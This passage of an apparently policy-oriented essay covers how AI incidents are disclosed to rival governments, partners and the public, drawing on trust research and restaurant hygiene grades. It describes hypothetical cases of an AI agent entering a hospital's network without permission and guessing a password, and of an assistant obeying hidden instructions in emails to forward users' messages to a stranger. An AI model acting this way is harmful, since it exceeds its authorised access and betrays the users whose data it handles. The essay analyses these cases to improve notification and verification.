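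If the channel opens, each side could send a harmless test message every month and time the reply. It would be a bad sign if the replies got slower whenever the countries quarrelled about something else, or if officials kept learning of incidents from the press. It would be equally bad if one country sent all the alerts, because although that country might have more accidents, the other might not be reporting its own.

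### A first notification

Like any early notice, the first message should be short. Suppose an American company's agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Washington could write:

> At about 03:10 Beijing time today, an AI agent run by an American company entered the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu without permission. The company stopped the agent at 05:45. It was testing the agent and had not told it to enter your network. We have found no sign that any US government agency ordered or took part in this. The agent used the staff account named below. We believe it read appointment lists. We don't yet know whether it changed anything. Please block the account and the three network addresses below, and check every change made since 03:10. The company is keeping its records. We will write again by 18:00 Beijing time tomorrow, or sooner if we learn of any danger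 to patients. Our duty officer speaks Mandarin and is available at the number below. Please confirm that you have received this.

The message leaves out the model's name, its test scores and how it guessed a password. The hospital doesn't need any of these to protect its patients.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would say the same thing, so the claim alone is almost no evidence. The account name and the addresses are better evidence, because an attacker who disclosed them would lose its access. Suppose Beijing thinks at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. If a government would hand over such details after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the odds of an accident rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. An attacker with a second way in might be willing to give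 up the first, so Beijing should keep looking.

Both sides should agree on the notification form beforehand and translate it. They should also agree not to publish a notification without asking the sender. A promise that a notification will never lead to sanctions would be harder to make, and probably neither country would believe it.

### Proving one fact without showing the rest

The missile sensor of 1987 answered a single question and concealed everything else. Researchers have proposed several ways to do something similar for AI.

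The simplest method is a *cryptographic commitment*. A company adds some random characters to a file, such as yesterday's activity log, and runs it through a *hash function*, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing even a comma in the log would change the fingerprint. The company then gives the fingerprint to the rival government. The government learns nothing about the log, because nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint and the random characters prevent anyone from finding the contents by guessing.

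If the two countries later disagree about what an agent did, the company can show the log, and the rival can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the log hasn't been changed. The company can also commit to each entry separately and reveal only the hour in dispute. This would have been a useful addition to the hospital message. A commitment stops people from rewriting the log after a dispute starts, but not from faking it earlier, because a false log also has a valid fingerprint.

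Restricted inspections of data centres could show whether a country is using its chips as it says. Inspectors would only need to check a small random sample. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the owner uses 1,000 of them for something secret. If inspectors can tell what a chip has been doing, checking 300 chosen at random gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

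The difficult part is telling what a chip has been used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save fingerprints of the weights they are training, while the owner keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors could later check that the two match. This requires chips whose logs the owner can't alter, built by a manufacturer both countries trust. China and the United States would be unlikely to trust each other's chips.

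A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation followed a rule without revealing the data. For example, it could show that a model got a certain score on an agreed test. These proofs take an enormous amount of extra computing.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic commitment | That nobody has changed a record since a certain date | Records that were false from the start | Ready now |
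| Counting chips at declared sites | That a site has the number of chips its owner declared | Undeclared sites, and what the chips do | Technically ready, if governments allow it |
| Sampling chip logs | That declared work accounts for the chips' time | Chips missing from the list, altered hardware | A research proposal that needs new chips or firmware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a calculation followed a stated rule | Whether the right model or data went in | Shown on small models, and too slow for large training runs |

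A low-tech alternative is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this could in principle avoid the trade-off. In practice, both states have to believe that the monitor would report a violation and that the other side's spies haven't infiltrated it, and both are hard to believe after Iraq. An international institution of the kind that more than 20 governments proposed in September would need to overcome these doubts before anyone gave it access to a data centre.

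For the next year or two, commitments attached to incident reports look like the best option. They take little effort to make, they reveal nothing until there is a dispute, and a country that refuses to make them has to explain why it wants to be able to change its records.

### Sharing among partners

Friendly governments can share much more, because they have little reason to fear that a partner will use the information to attack them. In 2024 the British and American AI institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and this July they published a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3. Partners still need to prevent leaks and protect trade secrets, but they can do so with ordinary confidentiality rules.

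Joint testing can also find things that a single institute would miss. In 2025, a group of national institutes led by Singapore tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A team in London or Washington could have machine-translated the prompts, but it would have struggled to tell whether an answer in Telugu was dangerous or just odd.

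Partners still forget to share information with each other, as Australia found out this autumn. A country without a frontier developer of its own can reduce this risk by dealing with the companies directly, as Singapore has done in an agreement with Anthropic. Such a deal covers only one company, and a developer under pressure from its own government may put that government first. The smaller country should therefore keep asking Washington for information, and should ask the developer for a deadline for incident notices, a named contact, and the right to publish its own test results.

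Rival states could copy the least sensitive part of joint testing. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same harmless questions on an open-weight model that anyone can download, then compare their scores. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or a secret test. They would learn whether they mean the same thing when they say a model failed, which they need to know before exchanging "best practices" can be much use.

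## Informing users and the public

A government that receives a vague alert can call the sender to ask what it means, but a user who gets an email from a chatbot company probably reads it in under a minute, then has to decide whether to change a password, stop using the product or ignore the message. Companies often hope that openness will also make users trust them more, but the evidence for this is mixed and mostly comes from fields other than AI security.

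### Does openness raise trust?

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how admitting to using AI at work affects trust. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, such as by adding that a person had reviewed the AI's output, and when disclosure was compulsory.

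Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. This is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. If disclosure lowers trust by 20% and exposure lowers it by 30% (an invented figure), staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three.

These experiments bear only loosely on AI security. Someone who discloses using AI to write an advert is admitting at worst to a slightly embarrassing shortcut, while a developer that reports a break-in is admitting to harm. Both disclosures reflect badly on whoever makes them, so a drop in trust wouldn't be surprising. After a break-in, the drop might also be justified, which fits O'Neill's point about well-placed trust.

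Research on governments is older and addresses the question more directly. *The effect of transparency on trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea, with 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. Some students read web pages about how officials had made a decision, what the policy was, or how well it had worked. Others read nothing. All then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

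In South Korea, a full account of the decision lowered perceived competence by 0.93 points, a balanced account of the policy by 0.4, and news of poor results by 1.06. The Dutch students hardly reacted. Those who read about poor results rated competence lower than those who read about good ones, but neither group clearly differed from the students who had read nothing. Even the difference between those two groups is doubtful, because the paper reports the overall Dutch result as significant at p = .158, although its cut-off is .05. Perceived honesty didn't rise significantly in either country.

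The researchers suggest that Koreans expect more of those in authority and so are more disappointed by their flaws. The topic could also explain the difference, since the Dutch students read about a city's air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft. Either way, the result matters to developers, because openness made officials seem less competent in one country and no more honest in either.

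*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 436 effect sizes, found that government transparency raised trust, with an average effect size of 0.13. If that figure is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the differences in trust between people. The effect was weaker for information published online, where AI developers publish nearly everything.

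Even 0.13 may overstate the effect of transparency on trust. In *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, Ripamonti (2024) reviewed 46 studies and found that surveys often linked transparency with trust, while experiments gave less clear results. Many surveys ask the same person whether the government is transparent and whether they trust it. Cheerful people may be more likely than gloomy ones to say yes to both, which would create a link even if transparency has no effect on trust.

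The most relevant study for AI is probably *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024), an experiment with 5,303 people in the Netherlands on consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear plant safety. Disclosures by regulators generally raised trust in the industries they oversaw, though only slightly and not in every case. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* measured trust in the regulators themselves among 1,546 people and found that explaining a decision raised trust in two of three agencies. Openness therefore doesn't seem to do much damage to trust when a regulator reports on a dangerous industry. This may not hold when a company reports on itself, and none of these studies tested an AI developer's disclosures about its safety results or incidents.

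### Warnings about AI

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people interpret information about AI's risks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or cards about the risks of asking chatbots for health information. Some of the cards also explained why chatbots make mistakes.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. They seemed to help people who already knew more about AI, and they made people who don't enjoy analytical thinking less confident. The study didn't measure whether people's decisions improved.

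A real warning would probably affect trust less than the cards in the study did. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and later write down their thoughts, which few customers would put up with. The comparison group did none of this.

The second experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is more discouraging. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But users who saw it were about as convinced that they were in the right as those who saw no banner, and no more willing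 to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". Security warnings could have a similar effect. A banner warning that an assistant may obey hidden instructions in emails might make people a little more suspicious without stopping many of them from connecting their inbox. A developer that knows about the problem should limit what the assistant can do with an email rather than rely on a warning, which costs much less but is a poor substitute.

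### Reading a poll about trust

A survey question about AI in general mostly measures how people feel about the technology. Someone may dislike AI but believe a particular company's incident reports, or use a chatbot every day without believing anything its maker publishes. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, but that figure doesn't measure how many trust them.

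The wording of survey questions about trust matters a lot. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the AI industry by averaging three answers. One question asked how far people trusted AI companies, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other two asked whether they trusted developers to "put safety over profits" and whether they trusted an AI's creators to be able to "control all current and future versions of the AI". For those two, "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

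Suppose one person thinks companies are greedy but competent and answers 4, "no" and "yes". Another has no opinion and answers 4, "not sure" and "not sure". Both score 4, but a company trying to regain trust would have to treat them quite differently, so it should look at the separate answers. It would learn even more by asking about one specific promise, such as "If this company's AI leaked your data, would you expect the company to tell you within a week?"

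People seem to prefer information from outsiders. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans favoured evaluation by independent experts over companies assessing themselves, and even over direct testing by the government. That doesn't mean they would believe any outsider. In two survey experiments with 1,195 people, *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* found that trust in a financial technology company fell when a lighter scheme replaced ordinary state regulation. But if people trusted the regulator, their trust in the company rose even under a scheme based on pledges.

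### Summaries and registers

For most disclosures, the safest choice is a short summary that links to the details. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) asked 40 news readers about notices that a journalist had used AI. About two-thirds preferred detailed notices, and most of the others wanted the option to open the details if needed. The study was small and covered journalism rather than AI security, but a summary with linked details suits both kinds of reader.

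A summary of a system card should begin with the worst result that matters to the reader, then say what the company did about it. "Testers got our model to reveal another user's data in 3 of 500 attempts. We have since fixed two of the three causes" is more useful to a customer than a paragraph on the company's commitment to privacy. Someone outside the team that built the model should write the summary, because the builders will struggle to notice which words nobody else understands.

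A *public register* lists incidents or approved systems in one place that anyone can search. Few ordinary users will ever open it, and knowing that the information is available may not reassure them either. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin found in *Latent transparency and trust in government* that telling Americans about their right to request government records had no effect on their trust in agencies, or slightly lowered it.

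A register can still protect people who never look at it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which managers know investors, insurers and journalists read. Comparable disclosure about AI is limited. Companies covered by the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but have no duty to tell the public. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their financial filings rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but these filings are about risks to the company's investors, so harm to a patient from a faulty system may not count as material.

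A useful register would number each incident and record its date, the product, the harm and whether the company has fixed the cause. It would also keep old entries when the facts change.

### What restaurant grades teach

A grade is the easiest disclosure to read. People who want grades for AI often have restaurant hygiene grades in mind. Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene in January 1998, which they could display at the door. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Nearly 30 other places later adopted grades, including New York, Seattle and South Korea. Later researchers found that someone had cited Jin and Leslie's health result in 61% of the local debates they identified.

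Later analysis did not support the result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had assumed it was true and planned a trial of grades in the Seattle area. When they worked out how many cases they would need, they found that food poisoning admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then reanalysed the effect of grading in Los Angeles using more than five times as much hospital data (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019).

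The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. But around 1994, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, and cases were still falling when grading began. Northern California was a bad comparison because it had no such outbreak. When Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California instead, the effect disappears. Food poisoning admissions fell by about 17% after grading began, both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading policies.

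The original model also assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, this assumption alone produces an apparent drop of about 24%. Without it, the estimate is a rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Jin and Leslie defended their finding of a decline relative to the rest of the state in a reply with the same title, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They suggested the grades might have improved hygiene across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the outbreak seemed to come mainly from one large egg ranch, which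 then began pasteurising its eggs. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, yet the supposed benefit appeared everywhere in the first three months. The critics' case is much stronger, and Jin and Leslie themselves accepted that results without the assumption about trends were more trustworthy.

Grades may still be useful. Jin and Leslie also found that inspection scores improved and diners changed where they ate, and nobody in this exchange re-examined those findings. Healio (2018) describes a study by Firestone and Hedberg in which salmonella infections fell after New York City required restaurants to post grades in 2010. But a similar fall after a new rule misled people in Los Angeles, so the New York result needs the same checks.

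Grades also depend on how strict the inspectors are. In Los Angeles, 58% of restaurants had an A when the scheme began and 83% had one by 2003, which could mean that kitchens had become cleaner or inspectors more lenient. LAist reported that 17 years into the scheme, officials admitted that restaurants with significant violations were still getting an A. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, reduced the effect of differences between inspectors in the Seattle area by averaging up to four inspections for each restaurant and ranking restaurants on the result.

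An AI grade would have all these difficulties and others. If food poisoning in a large county is too erratic to show whether restaurant grades work, serious AI incidents will be far less useful for judging AI grades. An average can also hide a low score in an area people care about. A company that scores 95 in nine areas and 20 in protecting users' data averages 87.5, which is a B.

It makes more sense to grade something narrow that everyone understands, such as how many days a company took to tell users about its last five incidents. If a regulator insists on an overall grade, it should be no higher than the company's grade in its worst area, and it should expire when the company changes the model.

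In the interviews behind *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants most liked the idea of AI labels from an unbiased third party. Whether labels affect trust is unclear. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes studies in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and others in which labels, including AI certificates, had no effect. Labels could also raise trust too much. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certificates made people trust a system more before using it and then watch it less carefully.

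### A notice to users

After an incident, users need to know whether it affects them and what to do. According to a meta-analysis of 127 papers that Zhou and colleagues cite, frightening messages work better when they come with information about how to respond.

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Marlo. It has 2 million customers, and 48,000 of them have connected Marlo to their email. The company discovers that Marlo has been forwarding some of their messages to a stranger. A good first notice might read:

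> **Marlo sent some customers' emails to a stranger**
>
> Between 6 and 9 March, someone sent our customers emails containing hidden instructions. When Marlo read them, it forwarded other messages from the same inbox to an outside address. We turned off Marlo's access to email at 14:20 on 9 March. This affects only the roughly 48,000 customers who had connected Marlo to their email, including you. We have checked 31,000 accounts and found forwarded messages in 1,310. We have not checked yours yet. We don't know who has the messages, or whether this also happened before 6 March. Look for password-reset emails that have arrived since 1 March, and change the passwords for those accounts, starting with your bank. Be suspicious of anyone who contacts you and mentions something from your email. We will never ask for your password. We will post another update by 18:00 on Thursday 11 March, even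 if we have nothing new. If you need help before then, call the number on your bill.

The company may be tempted to send this one instead:

> We take your privacy very seriously. Our team has quickly resolved an issue involving emails from an outside party. We found that it affected fewer than 0.1% of our customers. We have no evidence that anyone has misused their information. You don't need to do anything.

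A lawyer could defend nearly every sentence, but customers would come away with the wrong idea:

| Reassuring phrase | How the company could defend it | What the customer doesn't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Resolved" | Marlo can no longer read email | The stranger still has the messages |
| "Fewer than 0.1%" | 1,310 is 0.07% of 2 million | Among the accounts checked so far, the figure is 4.2%. At that rate, about 700 of the unchecked accounts are affected too |
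| "No evidence" of misuse | The company has found none | A thief would use a stolen reset link at the bank, where the company can't see it |
| "You don't need to do anything" | It is hard to defend | Changing a password today might prevent a theft |

The last sentence of the reassuring notice does the most harm, but it may also score best in a survey taken the same day, because customers who think nothing is wrong have no reason to trust the company less. A company that judges its notices by how much people trust it afterwards will therefore learn to write reassuring ones.

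Before a company sends a notice, it should test whether people understand it. Staff could show the draft to ten people who don't work there and ask whether it affects them, what they will do now, and when they will hear more. If four or more can't say what to do, the company should rewrite the notice. The test takes about half an hour, so it doesn't justify a long delay.

### Why journalists and consumer groups matter

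Even with a clear notice, customers still depend on the company's version of events. A customer can't tell whether 1,310 accounts is the real number, or whether the company ignored a warning in February. Journalists and consumer groups can investigate such questions for thousands of people at once. A journalist used government emails to work out where the warning about Australia's Medicare portal got stuck, which hardly any patient would have had time to do.

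Consumer groups can buy the product and test it, as they do with car seats. They hear complaints from many people, so they may notice a pattern even when each customer dismisses a strange email as bad luck. They can also compare companies, since a firm's three-day delay in notifying users is hard to judge without knowing how long other firms take.

Journalists make mistakes too. Newspapers need readers, and frightening headlines attract them. When California sued OpenAI, some readers could easily have mistaken its 80 reported losses of control for 80 cyberattacks. A reporter who relies on a company for early access may also go easy on it. Developers can reduce alarmist coverage by giving reporters a technical contact who is allowed to answer questions, and overly favorable coverage by briefing critical outlets at the same time as friendly ones.

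They should also publish the figures behind their summaries in a form that others can reuse. Nobody re-examined the food poisoning result for nearly 15 years, partly because hospital data were hard to get, and cities kept spending money on grades. Marlo's developer could release a table showing how many accounts were checked each day and how many had forwarded messages. A reporter could then see whether the 4.2% was rising and ask why.
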